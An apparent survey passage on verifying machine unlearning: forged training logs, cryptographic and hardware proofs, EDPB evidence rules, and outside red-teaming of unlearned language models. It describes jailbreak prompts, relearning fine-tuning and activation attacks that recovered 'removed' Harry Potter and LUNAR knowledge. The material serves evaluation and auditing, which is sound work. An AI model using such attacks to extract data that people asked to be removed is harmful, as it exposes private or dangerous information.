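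They also report that certified methods did not consistently make these attacks less successful, but this need not contradict the certificates. On a network of images from Flickr, the connection attack had an AUC of 0.902 against one certified method and 0.906 against a model retrained without the deleted connections, because the attacker could infer them from what remained. On the photography products, the AUC was 0.621 against another certified method and 0.542 against a retrained model. This difference from retraining is more suspicious, but turning it into a lower bound on ε would require repeated runs of both procedures.

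## Proving deletion to outsiders and regulators

An audit that estimates epsilon needs a cooperative developer, because the tester has to repeat training and unlearning many times. Someone who asks a company to delete their photographs usually gets only an email saying that the company has complied. The company has a motive to do nothing, since retraining is expensive and can make the model worse. This person, or a regulator acting for them, would therefore need more than the email as proof.

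Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that neither a model's final weights nor an ordinary training record is enough to prove that data was deleted.

### The same weights from different data

Training usually handles records in batches. For each batch, the program works out how each record would change the weights, then applies the average change. If Alice's photograph would raise a weight by 0.03 and the only other photograph in its batch would raise it by 0.01, the weight rises by 0.02. Two other photographs that would each raise it by 0.02 have exactly the same effect.

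A real model has far more weights, so a match is usually only approximate, but larger batches make it easier. Let σ² be the total variance of the update from a single record, b the number of records in a batch and τ a small distance. Thudi and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{a random batch's update is at least } \tau \text{ from the mean update})\le\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\tau^2}$$

Two large batches from the same source are both likely to be close to the mean, and so close to each other, even if they share no records. Training with or without Alice's photograph can produce the same file of weights, so inspecting the file cannot show that the photograph was absent.

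Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning should not be defined by how close the weights are to retrained ones, because a company could meet that definition without changing the model. This objection is strong against comparing two sets of weights, but weaker against certified unlearning, which compares the distributions that two fixed procedures produce. It is weaker there because a company that hand-picks its batches is not following the fixed procedure. Thudi and colleagues accept that certified methods offer rigorous guarantees, but add that someone still has to verify that the company used the certified algorithm.

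### A training record that omits the data

The company could offer both the weights and a log of its retraining. For each step, the log contains a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), the batch of training data and the settings. An inspector repeats the step and compares the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small differences because computers can round the same calculation differently. If every step matches and no batch contains Alice's photograph, the company appears to have retrained without it.

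But the company already has a genuine log from the original training. For each step that used the photograph, it can look for a batch without it that would have led to almost the same checkpoint, and enter that batch in the log instead. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

They tried this on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, a simple random search found replacements whose results were within about 10⁻⁶ of the real checkpoint. When they limited the search to 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the error was still below 10⁻⁴.

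One view is that unlearning is a property of the procedure, so the only auditable claim a company can make is that it used a particular algorithm designed to allow outside scrutiny. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) agrees that definitions based on a retrained model are generally not auditable, but replaces them with a statistical condition on the model's outputs. An auditor could test this condition without a retrained model, though only on a sample of outputs.

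### Can an inspector detect a forged log?

Forging works only if its errors are small enough to pass as rounding noise. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured that noise by repeating genuine training steps. For a similar digit-reading network, repeating a step on the same type of graphics processor gave errors of about 10⁻⁸, so the errors in Thudi and colleagues' forged steps were about 100 times too large. When Suliman and colleagues forged entire batches at standard precision, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the largest errors from genuine steps. An inspector who had measured the noise would reject those logs.

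The tolerance is harder to set when the company and the inspector use different hardware. An inspector with one type of processor might choose 10⁻⁸, but an honest company that trained on another type could produce errors of up to 10⁻⁶ and fail. If the inspector raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶, some forged steps may pass too. Suliman and colleagues found that the errors disappear if the inspector has the original software, hardware and random seeds and turns off automatic speed optimisations, but they consider it unrealistic to require this in every case. Forgeries also came much closer to passing when they replaced only one record in a batch of 100 and the training used a low-precision number format. The study's largest network had under six million weights, so the right tolerance for a large language model is unknown.

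There is also a mathematical reason to expect forging to be difficult. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, consider all the possible records that could imitate a given record's update to within a tolerance τ. Under mild assumptions, the size of this set shrinks at least as fast as

$$\tau^{(d-r)/2}$$

Here d is the number of values in a record, and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. If d − r is 20, halving the tolerance makes the bound about 1,000 times smaller. Dixit and colleagues conclude that a forger would need highly unusual data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests.

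That conclusion is less reassuring when the dataset contains near-copies. Two photographs taken a second apart may have almost the same effect on the weights, and neither looks unusual. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which describes a system for proving unlearning, reports that one kind of forging becomes highly effective when the deleted record has a near-copy in the dataset.

### A dishonest company that does retrain

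Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, tested whether a dishonest company could pass two kinds of check. (This is not the Zhang team that reviewed 132 unlearning papers.) The first check repeats the steps in the company's log. For the second, the data owner adds a small pattern to some of their images before training and labels those images wrongly, so a model trained on them learns to connect the pattern with the wrong label. After asking for deletion, the owner shows the model new images with the pattern. If the model still gives the wrong label, the company has probably kept the data. This second check can't help someone who discovers only after training that a model has used their data.

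Zhang and colleagues tried two forms of cheating. In the first, they forged the log. In the second, they retrained the model without the deleted records but chose batches of retained records that imitate the effect of the deleted ones. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The last column shows how well the model classifies the deleted images, out of 100.

| What the company does | Repeating the logged steps | Pattern test | Score on deleted images |
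|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original model | Has no retraining log | Fails | 100.0 |
| Retrains honestly | Passes | Passes | 83.6 |
| Retrains on hand-picked batches | Passes with zero error | Passes | 82.4 to 83.8 |
| Forges the log | Most errors below 0.001 | Fails | 100.0 |

Forging preserved the model's performance on the deleted images, but the pattern test detected it. The forgery could pass the other check only if the inspector tolerated errors of about 0.001, far above the noise Suliman and colleagues measured at standard precision.

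Hand-picking is harder to catch because the company has actually carried out every step in its log, so no tolerance is strict enough to expose it. However, the company gained little from it in this experiment. Its model did about as well on the deleted images as an honestly retrained one and took slightly longer to produce. Zhang and colleagues argue that the benefit is larger when the deletions leave some classes with few examples. But in the version that replaces each deleted image with its closest match, most of the gains were smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment shows that a company can pass both checks while breaking the rules, but it is weaker evidence that much of the deleted information survives.

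### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography lets outsiders check the procedure without seeing the data. The company first publishes a commitment to its data and weights, a kind of fingerprint that prevents it from swapping them later. It then proves that it ran a stated computation on the committed data and weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the person checking it learns nothing else about the data or weights.

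*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) applies this to deletion. The company first proves that it trained the model on a dataset D. When someone asks it to delete a record, it updates the model, then proves that it ran the unlearning algorithm correctly and that the record is not in the new dataset. The system was tested with three unlearning techniques on linear regression, logistic regression and neural networks.

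Such a proof does not by itself prevent hand-picking because, as Thudi and colleagues point out, a company can correctly carry out a computation on data it chose in order to cheat. *zkUnlearner* therefore selects the batches with publicly verifiable randomness, which the company cannot control. Because a random batch may still contain a near-copy of the deleted record, the company must also prove how closely each retained record's update resembles the deleted record's, so that the system can flag suspicious matches.

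The main obstacle is the amount of computation required, because a proof of training has to cover every calculation in every step, including the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier system needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. The paper describes proving every backward pass of a large language model as impractical with current techniques.

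Proving fine-tuning takes less computation if only the extra weights in an adapter change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a proving time of about 17 seconds per step for its smaller adapter, or roughly two days for 10,000 steps. Checking the final proof takes less than a fifth of a second on a laptop. *VeriLoRA* (2025) also proves each step of adapter training. A company could use such a system to show that it left a customer's records out of the adapter's training. The proof does not cover the main model's original training, which may have included those records.

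*ZK-APEX* (2025) reduces the computation needed for a proof in another way, with an approximate unlearning method designed so that its use is easy to prove. It is meant for personalised models on small devices.

Liang and colleagues' own system handles much larger models because it does not prove that any training or unlearning took place. The company commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses a text, then proves how well the committed model predicts that text without revealing the weights. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. An auditor could use this to measure how likely a model is to produce a passage that the company says it has removed, and the company could not tailor the model to the chosen passage.

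This is still a test, so a low probability for one passage does not rule out a leak through another prompt. The proof also uses a rounded copy of the weights. Khan and Sohel found that rounding can change how much an unlearned model leaks, so the company would need to show that the version it offers to users behaves like the rounded copy.

None of these systems proves that a company has removed pretraining data from a large language model. The 13-billion-parameter figure applies to testing a finished model, and *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* demonstrated its deletion proof on regressions and neural networks.

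### Trusted hardware

A special processor can provide similar evidence with much less computation. It runs a program in a protected area that the computer's operator cannot read or alter, then signs a statement identifying the program. *Proof of Unlearning* (2022) uses Intel's version, SGX, whose signature covers the code and data in the protected area.

Newer systems extend the protection to the graphics processors that run large models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. An outsider can trace the signature to the manufacturer before trusting the machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encrypted connection slows an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by less than 7%, and a 70-billion-parameter one hardly at all. These figures are for answering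 prompts, but the survey notes that organisations can also use the hardware for training.

Hardware is therefore the more plausible option for large models, although the outsider has to trust the chip manufacturer. Someone also has to read the program to check that it deletes the data, because a signature only identifies the software. A measurement taken at launch does not cover training data that the program reads later, unless the program records a fingerprint of that data.

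### What a valid proof leaves open

Both approaches can show that a stated procedure ran on stated data, but not that the procedure works. Even if the company has a valid proof that it ran gradient ascent, the removed material may come back after a little further training.

A proof that a record is not in the dataset may apply only to that exact record. A copy that differs by one comma has a different fingerprint, so it could remain in the data even if the proof is valid. The remaining records may also imply the deleted fact. And no proof about one computation can show that the company has destroyed every copy of the old model.

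The company might also prove that it updated a model but keep serving the old one. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) identifies this as a gap in existing systems. Proofs of individual answers could help close it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that these proofs show that an output came from a committed model. A user could then check that an answer came from the updated model, but the company would have to produce a proof for every answer that anyone wanted to check.

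### What European regulators ask for

Article 17 of the GDPR lists the grounds on which people can demand erasure, but does not set a technical test for whether their data has been removed from a trained model. Under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, national data protection authorities should check whether a company has given them "sufficient evidence" for its claim that a model is anonymous.

This is a request for documented testing, not mathematical proof. The opinion names several attacks that a company could test:

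- membership inference, and attribute inference, which tries to work out a personal characteristic
- regurgitation, in which the model repeats its training data
- exfiltration, which means getting data out of the model
- model inversion and reconstruction, which try to recreate training data from the model

The EDPB treats a model's resistance to the best-known current attacks as evidence about those attacks only. Authorities should also consider how often the company tested the model and how good the tests were. Ideally, they should check who ran the tests, when and how they ran them, what the results were, and what threat model the company's safeguards were based on.

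The amount of testing needed depends on who can use the model. A model that only employees can reach may need less than one that anyone can download. Authorities should also consider the time and money an attack would take, the technology available and the possibility that outsiders get access by accident.

Regulators can also ask about the procedure. The opinion suggests reviewing the code, auditing the company's documents and checking for privacy-preserving training methods, such as differential privacy. A cryptographic proof or a signed hardware report could be useful evidence, but the opinion requires neither. Thudi and colleagues suggest that a trusted regulator could verify training on behalf of users, who lack the resources to do it themselves.

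The anonymity standard does not fit a single deletion request well. It requires the likelihood of extracting personal data to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a company could remove all trace of Alice and still fail because the model leaks Bob's address. A company might also show that nobody can extract Alice's data but not that it retrained the model or removed her influence from the weights. The opinion does not specify what evidence would prove either.

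One practical way to handle complaints is for a company to voluntarily let people report that a model has memorized their data and explain how to reproduce the output. Both sides would then have a specific failure to test, and the company could repeat the prompt and assess which unlearning techniques would fix the problem.

A company that relies on a claim of anonymity must be able to support it. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents and other evidence that the safeguards were effective, it can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. When an authority finds that a company used data unlawfully, it can order the company to erase part of the dataset. If that is not possible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. In judging this, it may consider whether the company could retrain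 the model instead.

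## Releasing code and models for others to attack

Regulators who review a company's documents mostly see tests that the company chose. Deeb and Roger recommend that researchers who develop a method for removing dangerous knowledge publish the code and the models they applied it to, so that others can run their own tests and try to recover the knowledge. They also ask developers to state whether a method is meant to remove information or only make it harder to access, which lets outsiders know which claim to attack.

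The recommendation draws on *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier give a wrong answer. By 2019, researchers had proposed many defences against such inputs, and others had quickly broken most of those defences. Carlini and colleagues concluded that publishing code and trained models was one of the most useful ways to make sure an evaluation is eventually correct.

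### Why outsiders find what developers miss

Developers test a method against the attacks they have thought of, and have often adjusted the method to withstand those attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that people who have worked hard on a defence can easily assume it works, especially when the standard attacks fail. At that point the developers need to try as hard as they can to break it. An outsider hasn't spent months on the method and may be able to publish a paper by breaking it.

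Outsiders may also check claims that developers assumed were true. D'Angelo and colleagues timed methods for deleting connections from network data. On the small datasets that most papers use, some methods took longer than the retraining they were meant to avoid.

Publishing the code makes this kind of checking much faster. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defences against adversarial examples, found complete source code for only four of the defences it examined. According to Carlini and colleagues, rebuilding defences for that study took five times as long as testing them. At that ratio, published code would cut a sixty-day job to ten days.

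A paper may also leave out details that affect the result. Dorna and colleagues found that two standard benchmarks, TOFU and MUSE, use different formulations of NPO, so a reader can't be sure how to reproduce a model from the name "NPO" alone. If an outsider rebuilds a method and breaks it, the developer can blame the rebuilt version. Testing the developer's own model avoids this argument. Deeb and Roger tested a model that the developers of RepNoise, a defence against fine-tuning, had given them. After trying many training settings, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. They also ran their relearning test on the RMU developers' own model and recovered most of the lost accuracy, which confirmed their result from their own version.

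### How far the comparison with ciphers goes

Cryptographers have long published their designs for others to attack. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. The US government chose its encryption standard, AES, after a public contest in which cryptographers spent about two years attacking 15 candidate designs. People trust AES largely because many skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed.

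An unlearned model differs from a cipher in what it has to protect. Carlini and colleagues say that if a system depends on a secret, the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A cipher's key meets both conditions, but information left in a model after unlearning fails meets neither. A developer can't give Alice a new medical history, and anyone can download the model that still contains the old one.

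Publication is also harder to reverse. When someone breaks a cipher, its users can switch to another for future messages, although old messages that an eavesdropper recorded remain at risk. The developer of an open-weight model can release a better version but can't make people delete the first.

Evidence about a cipher also accumulates in a way that evidence about unlearning doesn't. Everyone who uses AES relies on the same design, so twenty years of failed attacks are relevant to the security of the next message. Each removal request involves different data and perhaps a different model. If nobody can recover a novel after a method is used to remove it from one model, that is only weak evidence that the method will remove virology papers from another.

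### The Harry Potter model

One of the first unlearned language models that researchers published for others to attack was a version of Meta's Llama 2 7B. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make the model forget the Harry Potter books. They used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 distinctive expressions and suggest generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They then trained the model to continue the original text roughly as it would have continued the generic version. This took about one hour on a graphics processor, compared with 184,000 hours for the original training.

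They tested the result with 300 prompts and a "familiarity" score, which counts answers that reveal details from the books or their themes. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while scores on general benchmarks fell only slightly. They concluded that they had effectively erased the model's ability to generate or recall Harry Potter content.

Eldan and Russinovich also reported some leaks. When they asked the model for famous fictional schools, it listed Hogwarts, and it could still produce the word "Mudblood" when given a description of the insult. They argued that such leaks revealed only what someone could learn from Wikipedia. They recognised that their tests could have missed others, so they published the unlearned weights, "encouraging the broader community to challenge it".

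Four months later, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, reported what happened when they did.

| What they tried | Result for the unlearned model |
|---|---|
| Prompts in Spanish and Russian | Still less familiar with the books than the original model |
| Two jailbreak prompts | Familiarity rose modestly |
| Opening lines or summaries of the books in the prompt | Familiarity rose |
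| Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences, about 10% of the books | Familiarity came close to the original model's |
| Trivia questions | About as accurate as the original, and better on short answers |
| Probes of the internal signals | As accurate as for the original on easy questions |
| Comparison with telling the original model to act ignorant | Unlearning lowered familiarity more |
| Questions on related subjects | Lost familiarity with English mythology and the making of the films |

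The trivia result is the most damaging because the questions gave the model no information about the books. The tests that used summaries or fine-tuning sentences did, so they needed a control model that had not been trained on the books. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the familiarity score favoured this method. A model scores highly by using terms specific to Harry Potter, and this model had been trained to avoid them. It could therefore score low and still be able to answer the questions. However, GPT-4 marked the short answers, and Eldan and Russinovich had found it inaccurate at a similar marking task.

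The outsiders' results also differed from the developers' on the developers' own kind of test. Both groups measured a large drop in familiarity from the original model to the unlearned one, but Lynch and colleagues found a drop of 77%, while the developers' figures work out to about 98%.

A month after that paper, *The Boy Who Survived* (Shostack, 2024) described a much smaller test on a 2019 home computer. Two of ten prompts produced explicit mentions of Harry Potter, and two more came close, one of them with a villain called "Voldemar Grunther". One answer identified "muggle" as a term from the Harry Potter series but named Terry Pratchett as the author. The same question had produced only a vague answer on the previous try.

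Shostack had not read the whole paper before testing and considers this an advantage. Someone who had read it might have assumed that "muggle" was among the 1,500 expressions and not bothered to ask. These mentions are no more revealing than the leaks the developers had admitted, so they don't show that the model remembered the novels' text. But they contradict the broader claim that it could no longer recall Harry Potter content.

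*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples of questions in Russian that drew out facts about the Harry Potter books. These few successes show only that leaks exist, while Lynch and colleagues measured the average over many prompts, so the examples need not conflict with the first row of the table. One of the questions also named the series, which gave the model part of the answer.

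The release worked as its developers had hoped. Outsiders needed only the weights and some new questions to show that the main claim was too strong. But Harry Potter is one of the best-known subjects a researcher could have chosen, and few people would know enough to write a similar test about a private citizen's life.

### LUNAR and the short course

In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that changes a small part of a model so that it says it can't answer questions about removed material. They tested it more thoroughly than Eldan and Russinovich tested theirs, including with three attacks by someone with full access to the weights. On a benchmark of invented legal contracts, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones never rose above 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers attributed part of the overlap to individual words that happened to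 match and to lucky guesses between two options.

In July 2026, a participant in a short online course published another test of LUNAR on the same benchmark. The participant had no special access and applied LUNAR to a public Llama 2 model. The share of removed facts that the model recalled on a single try rose from about 5% to 60%.

The course was BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, which is free and gives each participant 25 hours to complete a project, with weekly expert-led check-ins. BlueDot Impact also gives small grants for computing, and has reported 77 grants totalling just over $50,000, or about $650 each. Refuting a published claim of removal can therefore cost little.

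The 60% figure probably overstates how much the model had retained. The attack repeatedly scored the model's attempts against the correct answers, which could have trained some of those answers into it. The write-up reports no control test on a model that was never trained on the contracts. A second attack provides better evidence because it changed the model's internal signals without training. It recovered 45% of the facts from the unlearned model alone, and all of them when the participant also used the original model. Shen and colleagues tried a similar attack earlier and recovered nothing from two of their three models.

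However, the participant tested a version of LUNAR that changes one layer of the model, while Shen and colleagues ran their robustness tests on a version that changes several. The participant's results show that the one-layer version left the facts in the model, but they do not directly refute the published figures for the stronger version. Carlini and colleagues ask attackers to respect this distinction. An attack outside the conditions a developer specified can still be useful research, but it doesn't break the developer's claim.

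### What each kind of release allows

"Open" can refer to several different things, and they support different tests.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders can do | What they still can't do, or what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | Run the method on their own models and data, and look for bugs | Test the model that people actually use |
| Unlearned weights | Try any prompt, read internal signals and run relearning tests | Withdraw the information if the removal failed |
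| Original weights as well | Measure what changed and use the original to guide attacks | Avoid spreading the material, which is still in the original |
| Forget set | Ask about the exact items and check for missed copies | Keep the items private |

A retrained model would be a valuable control, but for a large model it usually doesn't exist.

Outsiders need a developer's code to test the claim that a method works in general, because they have to try it on new material, but to test the claim that one particular model has lost certain data, they need that model's weights. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing both and making sure that the published model is the one in the paper. They also recommend including a simple script that runs the whole system with one command, since the code that developers find fastest for their own tests may be hard for others to use.

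### Submitting code while the data stays private

The competition described in *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods without publishing all of the forget set. The organisers trained two language models, with one billion and seven billion parameters, to memorise short stories, invented personal biographies and real biographies from Wikipedia. They gave the teams both models and some of the data to develop their methods. Each team then submitted a program, which the organisers ran on forget and retain sets the teams had never seen.

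Teams submitted unlearning programs instead of the finished models that most machine-learning contests require. To produce a finished model, a team would have needed the private data, because an unlearning program has to be given the data it should remove. A team with that data could have cheated by training a fresh model on the retain set alone. Submitting programs prevented this and kept the test data private. It also let the organisers impose a time limit, so nobody could win with a method as slow as retraining.

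Twenty-four teams sent in more than 100 submissions. The organisers measured whether the models could still complete the removed documents or answer questions about them, whether they kept their general knowledge, and how well a membership inference attack could identify removed biographies. They converted the attack's AUC into a score:

$$\text{score} = 1 - 2\,\lvert \text{AUC} - 0.5\rvert$$

A score of 1 means the membership attack did no better than guessing. On the larger model, the second-placed team beat the winner on the combined memorisation tests, 0.944 to 0.827, but scored only 0.048 against the membership attack, compared with the winner's 0.847. If the contest had only asked the models questions, it would have ranked these two teams the other way round.

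Ramakrishna and colleagues take the score of 0.048 as a sign that information remained in the model, but an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024 would produce that score. An AUC of 0.976 would mean that the removed biographies still looked like training data, while 0.024 would mean that they looked even less familiar than biographies the model had never seen, so the unlearning had gone too far. The model clearly differs from a retrained one in both cases, but only an AUC of 0.976 suggests that the biographies are still easy to recognise.

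Running the programs also exposed practical failures. A bug stopped one team's program early on the larger model, and after fixing it the team came third on the smaller one. Another team would have come first on the larger model with an overall score of 0.711, against the winner's 0.706, but the organisers disqualified it because its model had lost too much general knowledge.

The contest tested whether methods worked on new data, but not whether the models could withstand new attackers. The organisers used the same fixed tests for every submission, and nobody studied each method to design an attack against it. A later round could give the resulting models to a second group of teams and reward them for recovering the private data.

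### What silence is worth

An openly released model may survive only because nobody has attacked it. Dorna and colleagues published more than 450 models for unlearning research, and people downloaded them over 20,000 times, an average of about 44 downloads per model. But download counts don't show whether anyone attacked the models, or how well.

The value of silence depends on the chance that people would have heard about a leak. Let s be the chance that a competent person seriously tests the model, b the chance that this person succeeds if the information is there, and p the chance that they publish a success. If outsiders never report a false leak, a period of silence multiplies the odds that the model is leaky by

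$$1 - s\,b\,p$$

If these chances are 20%, 80% and 90%, the result is about 0.86, so silence reduces the odds of a leak by only 14%. If the developer pays the same person to test the model and publish whatever happens, s and p are both 1. A failed attack then multiplies the odds by 0.2, a fivefold reduction. Publishing a model makes testing possible, but most of the evidence comes from knowing that someone has tested it.

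Famous models and bold claims attract attackers, as the Harry Potter case shows, but obscure ones may not. Shared test suites run only existing attacks, but they give less popular methods at least a basic examination. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) is one such suite for models that handle both images and text. It includes 12 unlearning methods and reports results for 10 of them under attacks on the model, its inputs and its outputs.

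### When release causes harm

If the removal has failed, publishing the model also publishes whatever the developer was trying to remove. This matters less when the original model is public. Anyone could already download Llama 2, so releasing the unlearned version gave people no new access to Harry Potter. But if a company tries to remove patient records from a private model, releasing that model for public testing could disclose the records that the patients wanted to keep private.

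A company with a private model can publish its code and demonstrate its removal method on harmless material. Deeb and Roger found that facts added by fine-tuning can be much easier to remove than facts from pretraining. Historical dates from the original training data would therefore be a better substitute for patient records than invented names added by fine-tuning. Outsiders would still be testing the method and not the private model.

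Publishing the forget set can repeat the harm even if the removal succeeded. SemEval avoided some of this risk by using invented people with social security numbers from a range the US government never assigns. Invented people don't help when outsiders need to check a real deletion. In that case, an independent body could keep the forget set private, run the testers' attacks on it and return only the scores.

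An unlearned model may also reveal what its developer wanted to remove. LUNAR trains a model to respond in a particular way to removed topics, which may help someone find them. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) investigates whether someone who can only query a model can discover which prompts its developer targeted. This hardly matters when the removed topic is a novel, but when a person has asked a company to forget them, even the request may be sensitive.

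Testers can cause harm too, by publishing a working attack. Software researchers often tell the company about a flaw and wait for a fix before publishing the details. This works for a hosted chatbot, whose owner can update it for everyone, but less well for open weights, because people can keep using the old file. Testers can publish the success rate and withhold the instructions, but then other researchers can't easily check the result. One compromise is to give the full details to a few independent reviewers, who repeat the attack and publish only whether it worked.

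### From an open model to a closed product

Open tests may also reveal little about the commercial systems that most people use. Shen and colleagues note that attacks requiring the weights are less of a concern if a developer keeps the model closed, and *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) makes a similar point about closed models that customers can't fine-tune. A company could therefore use a method that fails on open models and still keep the information from its users, especially if it also filters the model's answers.

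This reply supports a claim that the company controls the model's outputs, but not a claim that it has removed the data. If outsiders show that a method leaves information behind in open models, the company needs its own evidence that the method works differently on its closed model.

A good result on a small model is no easier to transfer to a company's product. A larger model may have learned the same fact from more sources or stored it differently, and the company may have changed the settings. Certifying the product therefore requires testing the product itself. Tests on open models are most useful for finding methods that don't work, so that nobody relies on them in a product.

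### Restricted access and paid testing

A company can let outsiders test a closed model without publishing it. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI does this. The company recruits outside experts, gives them instructions and asks them to record their prompts, the model's answers and how serious each problem is. Depending on the purpose, the testers may receive an early version without safeguards or the finished product.

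If a filter in the finished product blocks answers about the supposedly removed data, testers may not be able to tell whether the model still has that information. An early version without the filter could show this, but it may differ from the model the company releases. OpenAI's testers have used the ordinary product, a programming interface and special feedback tools, none of which lets them inspect the weights. To support a claim of removal, a company would also need to let testers run relearning tests, perhaps on its own computers so that it doesn't have to hand over the weights.

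Outside testers can reduce conflicts of interest, as Ahmad and colleagues argue, but the company usually still chooses the testers, sets the scope and decides what to publish. A regulator could reduce this influence by choosing the testers and having the company pay them a fixed fee, whatever they find. A bounty that pays only for successful attacks may attract skilled people, but those who fail have no reason to report how hard they tried.

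Independent researchers who test a commercial model without an invitation can face legal threats or lose their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies protect good-faith researchers from both. It also discusses a proposal for a research interface, with independent reviewers to help decide who gets access. These protections would let researchers test claims that the company would rather not have tested, but wouldn't give them access to the model's weights.

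Restricted testing is also expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues warn that its results can become outdated as a company updates its models. A clean report on the March version of a chatbot is weak evidence about the September version, particularly if the company has since trained the chatbot on new data that contains the removed material.

### What a record of testing should contain

A report that experts tested a model and found no leaks could describe an afternoon's work or a year's. A regulator can use a failed attack as evidence only if the testers record enough detail for someone else to judge how likely they were to succeed.

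Suppose a hospital has asked a developer to remove a set of patient records from a model. A useful report might say that three people, two of whom had previously broken published unlearning methods, spent 400 hours on the model over six weeks. They had the original and unlearned weights and $5,000 of computing time. They tried 12 kinds of attack, tuned each one and reported the best result. On a similar model with invented records hidden in it, the same attacks recovered 85% of those records. On a model that had never been trained on the invented records, they appeared to recover 2%. For the patient records in the unlearned model, the figure was also 2%.

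These details let the regulator compare the testers with the attackers the hospital worries about. If a likely attacker has $50,000 to spend, a $5,000 test is too small. The model with hidden records is the known-answer control. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same check for new attacks on image classifiers, including trying them on models deliberately built to be breakable.

The report should also identify the exact version of the model, list the attacks that failed, and include the prompts or store them where an independent reviewer can see them. Shostack's report did much of this in a few pages. It named the software, printed all ten prompts with their results, and explained why one doubtful answer didn't count. The test was tiny and had no control model, but a reader can see exactly how much testing supports its conclusion.

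A complete list of attacks doesn't show that the testers chose good ones. Carlini and colleagues include a long checklist in their guide but warn readers not to follow it mechanically, since a defence can pass every item and still be useless. The report should explain how the testers thought the unlearning method worked and why they expected each attack to get round it, so that another expert can look for an approach they missed.

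Finally, testers should register each project before they start, listing the model, the budget and a date for publishing the results. If a developer then commissions five teams and publishes only the report from the one that found nothing, readers can see from the register that four reports are missing. Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason.
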